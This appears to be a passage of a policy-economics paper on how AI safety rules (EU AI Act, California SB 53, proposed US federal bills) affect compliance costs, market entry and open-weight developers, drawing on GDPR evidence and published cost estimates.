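Specialists can benefit from open models even if they never use them. In Tsoy's model, the fee a specialist pays a lab for a closed model depends on what each would earn without a deal. Suppose access is worth $10 million to the specialist, the two have equal bargaining power, and serving the specialist costs the lab nothing. If the specialist has no alternative, they split the gain and the fee is $5 million. If a free open model would be worth $7 million to the specialist, the closed model adds only $3 million and the fee falls to $1.5 million. A rule that removed the open model would cost this specialist $3.5 million, even if the rule imposed no requirements on the specialist.

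*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyses a market in which two specialist firms buy fine-tuning and computing from one AI developer. In this model, computing subsidies benefit consumers only when computing and data preparation costs are relatively low. Policies that encourage the specialists to compete on price benefit consumers only when those costs are relatively high, while policies that encourage them to compete on quality always benefit consumers. Subsidising computing is therefore an unreliable way to compensate small firms for compliance costs.

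*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four ways of releasing a model that people could misuse: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some conditions. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get similar abilities elsewhere, so it gives attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. The paper analyzes social welfare rather than competition between developers, but it gives a reason to judge a restriction partly by which substitutes are available, which also determines how much a specialist loses.

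### What would show whether a rule helps entry

In these models, a new firm enters if it expects to earn more than it costs to enter. A safety rule therefore raises entry if:

increase in the entrant's expected profit > increase in its costs of entry and compliance

The left side can be positive if the rule makes incumbents' products less attractive, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, or makes the original developer do safety work that specialists would otherwise pay for, as in the fine-tuning game. It is likely to be negative if incumbents already meet the standard or respond by becoming less open, or if the rule removes an open model that specialists use. The right side depends mostly on whether the law exempts small firms.

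To judge how a rule affects entry, researchers need to measure how it changes an entrant's expected profit after compliance costs. They can't observe this change directly, but they could estimate parts of it. For example, they could train two versions of the same model, one to the safety standard for large firms and one to the standard for small firms, and compare them on customers' real tasks. The difference would show how much more performance an incumbent loses under the rule than an entrant does. Buyers' choices between the versions would show whether they care more about that difference or about safety.

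Xu and colleagues propose a similar experiment to measure lock-in. Researchers would randomly assign application teams different amounts of experience with one model, then record what it costs each team to adapt that model and a rival's to new tasks. If most of the experience carries over to the rival's model, teams can switch easily and incumbents have less power to keep entrants out.

Even a good estimate of entry would not show whether a rule was working, because some firms may enter by ignoring it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines the ideal outcome as one in which firms that fail the standard stay out and firms that meet it stay in. Regulators often can't inspect a closed model's weights or training, so they have to judge compliance from its answers. Their test can let in unsafe firms if it is too easy or drive out safe ones if it is too strict. A fall in entry could therefore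 mean either that the rule is too burdensome or that it is keeping out firms that fail the standard.

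## What compliance costs and whether it keeps firms out

Safety rules will keep few firms out of the market if complying with them costs little compared with training a model and hiring staff. Published estimates of compliance costs, nearly all of them forecasts, range from a few thousand dollars to more than a million, partly because they cover different rules.

### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

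Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry. Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), used the term for any advantage that lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new rivals. High start-up costs can qualify, even if the established firms once paid them too. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), counted only costs that a new firm must bear and established firms do not.

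Suppose every developer has to spend $5 million testing each new model. If this deters some start-ups and the incumbents can then charge more, the tests are a barrier in Bain's sense but not in Stigler's, because the incumbents pay for them too. A rule that exempted models already on the market would be a barrier under both definitions. The EU's AI Act includes a temporary exemption of this kind, giving developers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The American state laws instead spare firms with little revenue.

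A critic and a supporter of a testing duty may therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether it is a barrier, because they define the word differently. Bain's definition is more useful for predicting how many firms will enter, and Stigler's is more useful for judging whether a rule treats newcomers worse than incumbents.

### Fixed and proportional costs

A fixed cost is the same however much a firm sells. Writing a safety framework, testing a model before release and paying an auditor are mostly fixed costs. Proportional costs, such as wages for people who review flagged conversations, grow with sales. The table uses invented figures to compare a fixed cost of $2 million a year with a proportional cost of 0.5 percent of revenue.

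| Annual revenue | Fixed cost of $2 million, as a share of revenue | Proportional cost of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | $100,000 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | $2.5 million |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | $100 million |

A firm needs revenue above F/x to keep a fixed cost F below a share x of its revenue. For example, a firm needs more than $200 million in revenue to keep a $2 million cost below 1 percent.

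Revenue is a poor measure of what a start-up can afford before it has sales, because it pays its bills with investors' money. The $2 million bill would be trivial for a new lab that has raised $2 billion to train a frontier model, since it is only 0.1 percent of the lab's funds. But a specialist firm with $20 million in sales and a 15 percent profit margin would lose two-thirds of its $3 million profit.

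### Published estimates for AI rules

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated compliance costs in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote for the European Commission before it proposed the AI Act. CEPS, the research institute that led the work, explained the main figures in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The figures cover high-risk systems, such as software that assesses students, so specialist firms would pay these costs more often than the labs that train general models. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article critical of the Act, cites a later estimate by the German AI Association.

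The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers the compliance burden for general-purpose models under a European Parliament draft. That draft was stricter than the other options then under negotiation and would have applied to open-source models too. The analysis counted five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system (procedures for checking and recording a firm's work). The Future Society used the results to argue for stricter rules.

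*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, collects official estimates of what compliance would require. California estimated the cost of new privacy rules, including some on automated decisions, and the US Commerce Department estimated the time that developers of very large models would need for a proposed quarterly report. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart also asked several language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE bill as it stood in June 2025, when it still required outside audits.

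| Source of estimate | Rule | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPS | EU proposal, high-risk systems | New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| German AI Association | EU AI standards | Certification and staff | About €300,000 a year |
| The Future Society | EU draft, general-purpose models | Tests, outside evaluation, documentation | €0.8–1.4 million per model |
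| California | Privacy risk assessments | 120 hours of staff time | $6,768 in the first year |
| California | Automated decisions | 240–360 hours of programming | $21,874–32,810 in the first year |
| US Commerce Department | Proposed reports on large models | Staff time | 333 hours a year, if 15 firms report |
| Rinehart, using language models | New York's RAISE bill | Staff time | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 |

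Complying with the RAISE bill would cost between $108,000 and $283,000 in staff time in the first year, at the $100.61 an hour that California assumed for lawyers. That is far less than the sums cited in political arguments about AI laws, but it excludes auditors' fees and computing.

The language models' estimates for the Commerce Department's proposal ranged widely, from 280 hours for ChatGPT and 380 for Grok to 1,140 for Claude. Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs, but for this rule only Claude's figure was far above the official 333 hours. Trade associations also told the department its estimate was too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested an annual cost of $570,000 to $815,500. Rinehart has better evidence that official estimates are unreliable from a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, who found one estimate that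 was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

Small firms may also pay more per hour of work. California assumed that companies would use their own staff for a risk assessment, at an average of $56.40 an hour. A firm that hired a cybersecurity consultant at Rinehart's market rate of $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for the same 120 hours, instead of $6,768.

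The most widely quoted estimate of what the AI Act would cost European businesses is much too high. The Center for Data Innovation put the cost at €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied that the Center had probably taken an estimate from a CEPS study, a 17 percent increase in costs, and applied it to all spending on AI. The study assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, which alone would cut the total to about €3 billion. Even for those systems, the 17 percent applied in full only to firms that weren't already doing anything the Act required.

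Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, argues against separate state AI laws by citing compliance costs of nearly $16,000 a year for small Californian businesses, but that figure is for privacy and cybersecurity rules. SB 53 costs most of those businesses nothing because they do not train frontier models.

### Compliance compared with the cost of a model

The Future Society's estimates can be compared with two measures of what a model costs. One is the Future Society's own figure for total investment, which includes buying chips and paying staff for a year. The other is the cost of renting chips at the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3. The last column assumes that a euro is worth $1.10.

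| Training compute (FLOP) | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment | Share of chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% | About 53% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% | About 6% |
| 2.15 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% | About 3% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% | About 1% |

Compute rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but the compliance cost rises by only about 70 percent. Most of this cost is therefore fixed, which makes it a greater burden for developers of smaller models. The Future Society calls it negligible, which is fair for a lab investing €2 billion but less so for an efficient developer that rents its chips and employs few people. The true cost of most models is between the two measures, since chip rental leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

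Developers never had to pay the 53 percent in the first row, because the final AI Act generally requires the expensive tests only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, where compliance would cost about 6 percent of chip rental. A company that can raise $17 million for chips, and more for salaries, can probably raise another million. But the Future Society assumed that developers already had people testing their models for dangerous behaviour and counted only the additional staff. A newcomer would have to hire the whole team. An open-weight developer that spent $1 million on a worst-case test, in which it tries to make its own model dangerous, would roughly double its compliance cost.

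As computing gets cheaper, compliance will become more expensive relative to it, since most of the compliance cost is salaries. If the price of an operation halved, renting chips for 10²⁵ operations would cost about $8.5 million, and the same compliance work would cost almost 13 percent of that.

Compliance costs are far higher relative to the cost of a typical fine-tune. Training DeepSeek-V3 on another billion tokens costs about $380, so even the cheapest compliance package in the table would cost more than 2,000 times as much. Few specialists have these duties today, because their fine-tuning falls far below the EU's threshold for responsibility. If a law did require every modifier to test the whole model, a specialist with $20 million in sales that released four versions a year would pay about €3.3 million, or 18 percent of its sales. A duty that applies to each version would therefore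 discourage the frequent small updates that cheap fine-tuning makes possible.

### How firms have complied with SB 53

Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. The company noted that it and other labs already published system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and risks, and that the law made such practices mandatory. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers can use these cards to publish the risk assessment results the law requires.

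For an established lab, the law therefore costs much less than the lab's safety work as a whole:

added cost = spending under the law − spending without it

If a lab would have spent $10 million on testing and publishing its results anyway, and now spends $10.3 million, the law has cost it $300,000. A newcomer that would have spent nothing bears the full cost of every duty it owes. California removes most of this disadvantage by giving developers lighter duties until their revenue exceeds $500 million.

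Even a large lab has had trouble with compliance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI published a framework that promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It did publish results under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

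Even if the accusation is right, the maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, a negligible sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Damage to its reputation could cost it more. The case also gives other developers a reason to promise less. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A lab that commits to twelve specific ratings could break the law by missing any one of them, so it would be safer promising only "appropriate assessment".

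*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, had warned that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The accusation against OpenAI came from outsiders who compared its published documents. Weak checks keep compliance costs down, but they also put firms that comply at a disadvantage to firms that don't.

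Ziosi and colleagues want California to develop a stronger system for evaluating and verifying what companies tell it. That would probably raise costs for large developers, and the state would bear some of the cost. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* predicts that outside reviews would improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside a company, but would also cost money and put confidential information at risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favour rigorous outside assessments of leading companies' safety and security practices.

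Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028, but the cost of these audits is uncertain. The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation of a model would cost €101,000 to €410,000, depending on the model's size. An audit of how a whole company follows its safety framework could easily cost more.

### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, has a longer record. Many of the services that websites buy from technology vendors, such as advertising and visitor statistics, use personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the vendors of more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15 percent. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration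 in the vendor market rose by 17 percent.

Vendors owned by Facebook and Google gained the most relative to other vendors. The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but Johnson and colleagues found that they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most closely.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. The GDPR did not apply to websites with audiences outside the EU, but they too reduced their connections to vendors.

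In these studies, the websites decided which vendors to drop. They may have found large vendors easier to check, or their lawyers may have felt safer with familiar names. AI customers could do the same. A hospital might choose a closed lab with security certificates over a specialist with ten employees, even if both obey the law. The specialist would then lose sales without having spent much on compliance, and an estimate of compliance costs would not include those lost sales. The recovery by the end of 2018 suggests that this caution can fade, but perhaps not in fields that regulators watch closely, such as cybersecurity.

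Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, report much larger effects. They studied 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the GDPR took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, without counting the value of better privacy. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, the law did make European apps less intrusive.

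A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that the study had no control group of comparable apps that the GDPR did not affect, and argues that it probably overestimates how many apps left because of the law. For example, if Google had removed neglected apps during the same months for its own reasons, the study's estimate would include those removals. The finding that a third of apps left because of the GDPR is therefore better treated as an upper limit.

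These results are more relevant to specialist firms than to developers of frontier models. An app is cheap to make and usually earns little, so a developer who expects a $15,000 profit won't build one if compliance costs $20,000. The same $20,000 would not change the plans of a company about to spend $17 million on chips. Fine-tuned models are like apps in that many people can afford to try making one and most attempts will earn little. A duty on everyone who modifies a model could prevent many of these attempts. Many would have failed anyway, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

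The GDPR applies to small companies with few exceptions, whereas the American AI laws put their main duties on large developers. The AI laws should therefore have a smaller direct effect on entry than the GDPR did, even if both make customers more cautious.

### Compliance costs by size of firm

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the smallest firms do not always carry the heaviest burden relative to their size, as they would if compliance costs were entirely fixed. To measure the share of each firm's wages spent on complying with regulation of every kind, they scored 19,636 kinds of job task by how closely each related to regulation. They then combined the scores with pay data from about 1.2 million American workplaces for 2002 to 2014. The average share was 1.34 percent on their strictest measure and 3.33 percent when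 work on taxes was included.

Firms with around 500 employees had the heaviest compliance burden. In the published version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang report that the share of wages these firms spent on compliance was 47 percent greater than the smallest firms' share and 18 percent greater than the largest firms' share. If the smallest firms spent 1 percent of their wages on compliance, mid-sized firms would spend 1.47 percent and the largest about 1.25 percent.

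Trebbi and colleagues attribute the pattern to two causes. Many rules exempt small firms, so the burden grows as a company loses its exemptions. Beyond about 500 employees, a company can give compliance work to specialists and spread their cost over a larger business. They found no sign that uneven enforcement contributed much.

State AI safety laws in the US could produce a similar pattern. A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue faces the same framework, reporting and audit requirements as Anthropic. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it would take 0.4 percent of the smaller company's revenue and about 0.003 percent of Anthropic's $65 billion. Firms sometimes respond to such thresholds by staying small, and Trebbi and colleagues cite European research that found unusually many small firms and unusually few mid-sized ones. An AI company has little reason to stay small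 to save $2 million, since it would have to give up far more in sales.

The study is less useful for judging whether compliance costs keep new firms out. It covers firms that were already operating and does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which newcomers face first. It also excludes fees for outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys, these fees make up only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, but the share is probably higher for a start-up with no compliance staff, so the study may understate the burden on the smallest firms.

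### Compute, data, talent and scale

The market for leading AI models was already concentrated before any of these AI laws applied. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving another customer costs little. If each of n firms pays F to train a similar model, and serving costs c for each of the Q units that customers buy, their combined cost is:

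total cost = n × F + c × Q

The Future Society puts the cost of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations at about €2 billion, so three labs that each build one spend about €4 billion more than a single lab would. Compliance adds €1.4 million per lab, so removing that cost would hardly change how many labs the market can support.

Vipra and Korinek list further obstacles for newcomers. Chips, good data and skilled researchers are scarce. Companies that entered early have an advantage, and one company can produce several models more cheaply than separate companies can. Vipra and Korinek reject a senior Google engineer's claim, in a leaked memo of May 2023, that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant protection from new rivals. But they expect strong competition among models behind the frontier.

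The prediction about models behind the frontier has held up well, as the many open-weight models of 2026 show. At the frontier, the tendency towards a single supplier has been weaker than the theory implies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell leading models, and in early December the best open model was about three months behind. One possible reason is that serving customers has become more expensive. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per software engineering task, and competition among hosts keeps an open model's price fairly close to the cost of computing. When agents use that much computing per task, training makes up a smaller share of total costs, so a second or third lab can survive more easily.

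Open weights also let hosts and specialists enter without paying for training. A safety rule that led developers to stop publishing weights could therefore concentrate the market far more than the cost of reports and tests does. Compliance is also a larger share of entry costs for hosts and specialists than for a frontier lab, because they spend so much less on everything else.

Vipra and Korinek treat market concentration as a reason for regulation as well as a possible result of it. They suggest standards for safety, privacy and fair access, similar to the rules for public utilities, because competition among only a few suppliers may not be enough to maintain quality. They warn that incumbents may lobby for rules that hurt their rivals. Intense competition is also risky, because developers may release models sooner and spend less on safety research to stay ahead.

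### What firms gain from rules

A buyer usually can't tell how carefully a small AI company has tested its product. Suppose the company has 50 customers and each spends $20,000 investigating it before signing a contract, for a total of $1 million. If they all accepted one outside assessment costing $300,000 instead, the company and its customers would together save $700,000. A well-known lab gains less from such an assessment because buyers already trust it, so common standards can help new firms more than incumbents.

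A specialist can recover its own share of the cost if it gains enough sales. The German AI Association estimates that certification and staff cost about €300,000 a year, or roughly $330,000. A firm that keeps 60 cents of each additional dollar in sales after the cost of serving customers would need $550,000 in new sales to cover that, which is 2.75 percent growth for a firm with $20 million in revenue. A single contract with a hospital group might be enough, but a company selling writing software to novelists may have no customers who care about the certificate.

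Developers also save money when jurisdictions have similar rules. CSIS found that the same few measures, including a safety framework, a published version of it and an assessment of risks, keep appearing in American and international legislation. A developer can therefore prepare much of the material once and use it in several jurisdictions. Differences in detail, such as states' different deadlines for reporting incidents, reduce the saving.

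Firms may want clearer rules more than lighter ones. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus proposals, reports that businesses and others repeatedly asked for clarity on how to apply existing rules, often more than for changes to them. The Commission estimated that the proposals would save businesses up to €1.3 billion a year in administrative costs. That total includes savings from changes to rules on data, cookies and cybersecurity reports, so it doesn't measure the savings from changes to the AI Act alone.

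A rule that prevents a disaster also benefits people who never buy an AI product. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and spend €1.4 million on compliance for each, or about $31 million in all. If the rule cuts the annual probability of an incident causing $1 billion in damage by 3.1 percentage points, it prevents about as much expected damage as it costs. This calculation leaves out deaths and injuries, which would strengthen the case for the rule, and higher prices from weaker competition, which would count against it.

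## Release approval and liability for modified models

Most of the compliance costs in the published estimates are for work that a developer can schedule, such as writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor. Under a release approval rule, a developer needs an authority's permission to release a model, or the authority can block the release, so the developer cannot know in advance how long the decision will take or what it will be. Liability for later harm is even less predictable, because the amount depends on how other people use the model and the claim may come years after release.

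Release approval and liability are both heavier burdens for a developer that cannot recall its model. The developer has to satisfy the regulator before it publishes the weights, and it may be liable for copies it no longer controls.

### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a 269-page discussion draft on AI that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only frontier models, followed in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. In October Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December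 (Targeted News Service).

| Proposal | Coverage | Who tests | Who may stop a model | Stronger state safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties for richer developers | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | Overridden |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Kept |
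| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Overridden |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three bills. They rank the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards, and they note that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

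### How the FRONTIER Act treats rich start-ups

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same compute threshold as the states but classifies developers differently. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if revenue exceeded $5 billion and spending exceeded $10 billion.

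Under the state laws, a start-up with $2 billion from investors and $50 million in annual sales is exempt from the heavier duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would become a large developer once it had spent $1 billion. It would then have to publish a safety framework, undergo an independent audit every year, and pay a fee to register with the Commerce Department. Spending on security and evaluation counts towards the $1 billion, so a start-up that spends more on them becomes subject to the heavier duties sooner.

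The bill would require every frontier developer, whatever its size, to publish a report with each new model and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Only very large developers would face the most expensive requirement, which is to hire a licensed organisation to report on their safety at least every six months. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, described the bill as covering only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but that is roughly right only for the six-monthly safety reports. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a small developer that published a report 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million. The state laws reserve their main penalties for large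 developers.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This protects small developers as computing gets cheaper, but the department could never extend the Act to an efficient model such as GLM-5, however capable its successors became.

### Published weights and fine-tuned copies

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models and, like California's SB 53, counts publishing weights as deployment. It also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, provided the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first sells access to a model and publishes the weights three months later would therefore need a second report, while one that publishes the weights on the first day would need only one. The extra report is a small burden, but it penalises the more cautious developer.

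Another provision favours open developers, since a large developer's framework has to cover the security only of "nonpublic model weights".

The July text does not make clear who is responsible for a fine-tuned copy. A model's compute includes any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and the phrase is not limited to the developer's own earlier models. A specialist that fine-tuned somebody else's frontier model might therefore count as having trained one. SB 53 has the same ambiguity, but under the July text a wrong guess could lead to daily penalties. The revenue and spending tests would still exempt nearly all specialists from the framework and the audits.

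The original developer has no separate duty to monitor versions that others have modified. It may still have to consider them in its risk assessment, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that deploying a model contributes to, and deployment includes offering the model for modification.

The same definition restricts a defence that open developers often use, that a new model adds little to what people can already get. A developer may disregard information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so it could cite a textbook but not a rival's open model. This stops each release from raising the baseline for the next, but it also prevents a developer trying to catch up from citing the leader's model to show that its own is harmless.

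### Emergency orders

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the July version would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order requires a preliminary finding and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts up to 90 days, and can continue only if the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation is a crime.

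A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released 64 days behind the closed frontier, and a 135-day delay would have put it 199 days behind.

These orders restrict only what the developer does with its model, so they do not apply to copies that others hold of published weights. A Secretary with doubts about a closed model can wait for better evidence, but waiting may mean losing the chance to act on an open one. An open developer is therefore more likely to receive an order based on weak evidence.

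Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). If that duty extends to every copy, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a covered model. California's SB 1047 avoided this by limiting its shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

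### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Critics say the SAFE AI draft would also create one, though Hashim and colleagues describe a slightly different process. Government evaluators would test each model before the company used it internally or released it. The model would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

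If the government does nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to a power to block can go ahead. The difference shrinks if the developer may not deploy until the evaluators have finished, because a slow test then delays a release as much as a slow licence decision. The critics are therefore close to right about the practical effect, although the licensing label fits the MONITOR Act better.

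The draft's blocking power also looks broader than its sponsors first described it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs spoke of "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

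How long developers wait would depend heavily on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), discussing a federal blueprint that relies on CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, argues that a review requirement has force only in proportion to the centre's capacity. Suppose CAISI can test two models a month and developers submit three. After a year, twelve models are waiting and a new applicant faces a six-month queue. The agency might well review the best-known labs' models first, since they seem to matter most, and leave the newcomer's until last.

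The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It could be cheaper for start-ups as well, if the government did not charge for it.

The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the resources companies put into development. This power could affect competition more than the tests. Hashim and colleagues welcome it as a way to stop AI research from running without human control. But a uniform limit on growth would also preserve the companies' current ranking. Amazon's Ergo is 45 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Raschka's composite measure. If neither company could gain more than 20 points a year, Amazon could close the gap only if Anthropic gained less than that. A limit on the absolute level of capability would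 not have this effect, because followers could still reach it.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would make it much harder to stop a release. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

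The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

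Evaluators would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Low prices would help start-ups, but a weak audit does little to reassure their customers, who would probably keep trusting the labs they already know.

This system is less risky than a licence for a developer above the draft's low compute threshold, because the developer can publish unless the government wins in court. The main danger for a small developer is the lawsuit itself. An established lab can afford to fight one while selling its older models, but a start-up with a single product might agree to delay its release because it could not afford a court case, even one it would win.

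After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

### The voluntary federal review

Some frontier models already go through a federal review before release, under a June 2026 executive order from President Trump. Although the review is voluntary, Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A White House task force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

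The review apparently leaves out open-weight models. Mark MacCarthy, who writes on technology policy, has argued for including them. The safety argument for doing so is strong, because a check before release is most valuable when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

In the short term, reviewing only closed models favours open developers. Such a review lasting 30 days would have cut the best open model's lag in early December from 93 days to 63, while reviewing open models too would have left it unchanged.

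Open developers' advantage may not last. Closed labs are learning what federal reviewers look for, and they can tell cautious customers that the government has examined their models. If Congress makes the review compulsory and extends it to open weights, open developers would have to meet standards they had no part in shaping, based on methods developed for models with filters and account controls. They could reduce that risk by asking to join the voluntary review now, with tests designed for models that anyone can modify.

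### Two developers in one approval process

Suppose a law requires approval for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An incumbent lab with $65 billion in annual revenue and an open-weight start-up that has raised $2 billion submit equally capable models. The start-up spends $30 million a month. Evaluators need 60 days to test a model and another 30 to test what it could become through fine-tuning. The regulator then takes 30 days to decide. These figures are invented to illustrate where the process treats the two companies differently.

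| Stage | Incumbent lab | Open-weight start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 60 days, with the lab's filters in place | 90 days, including retrained versions |
| Decision | 30 days; the regulator can attach conditions on use | 30 days; conditions on use are hard to enforce |
| Cost of waiting | $320 million in lost sales, if the new model would add 2% to revenue | $120 million in running costs |
| Share of resources | 0.5% of annual revenue | 6% of all the money it has raised |
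| After a refusal | Adds safeguards and applies again | Has to change the model itself, or sell it as a closed service |
| If a danger appears later | Withdraws or corrects the model | Cannot recall the copies |

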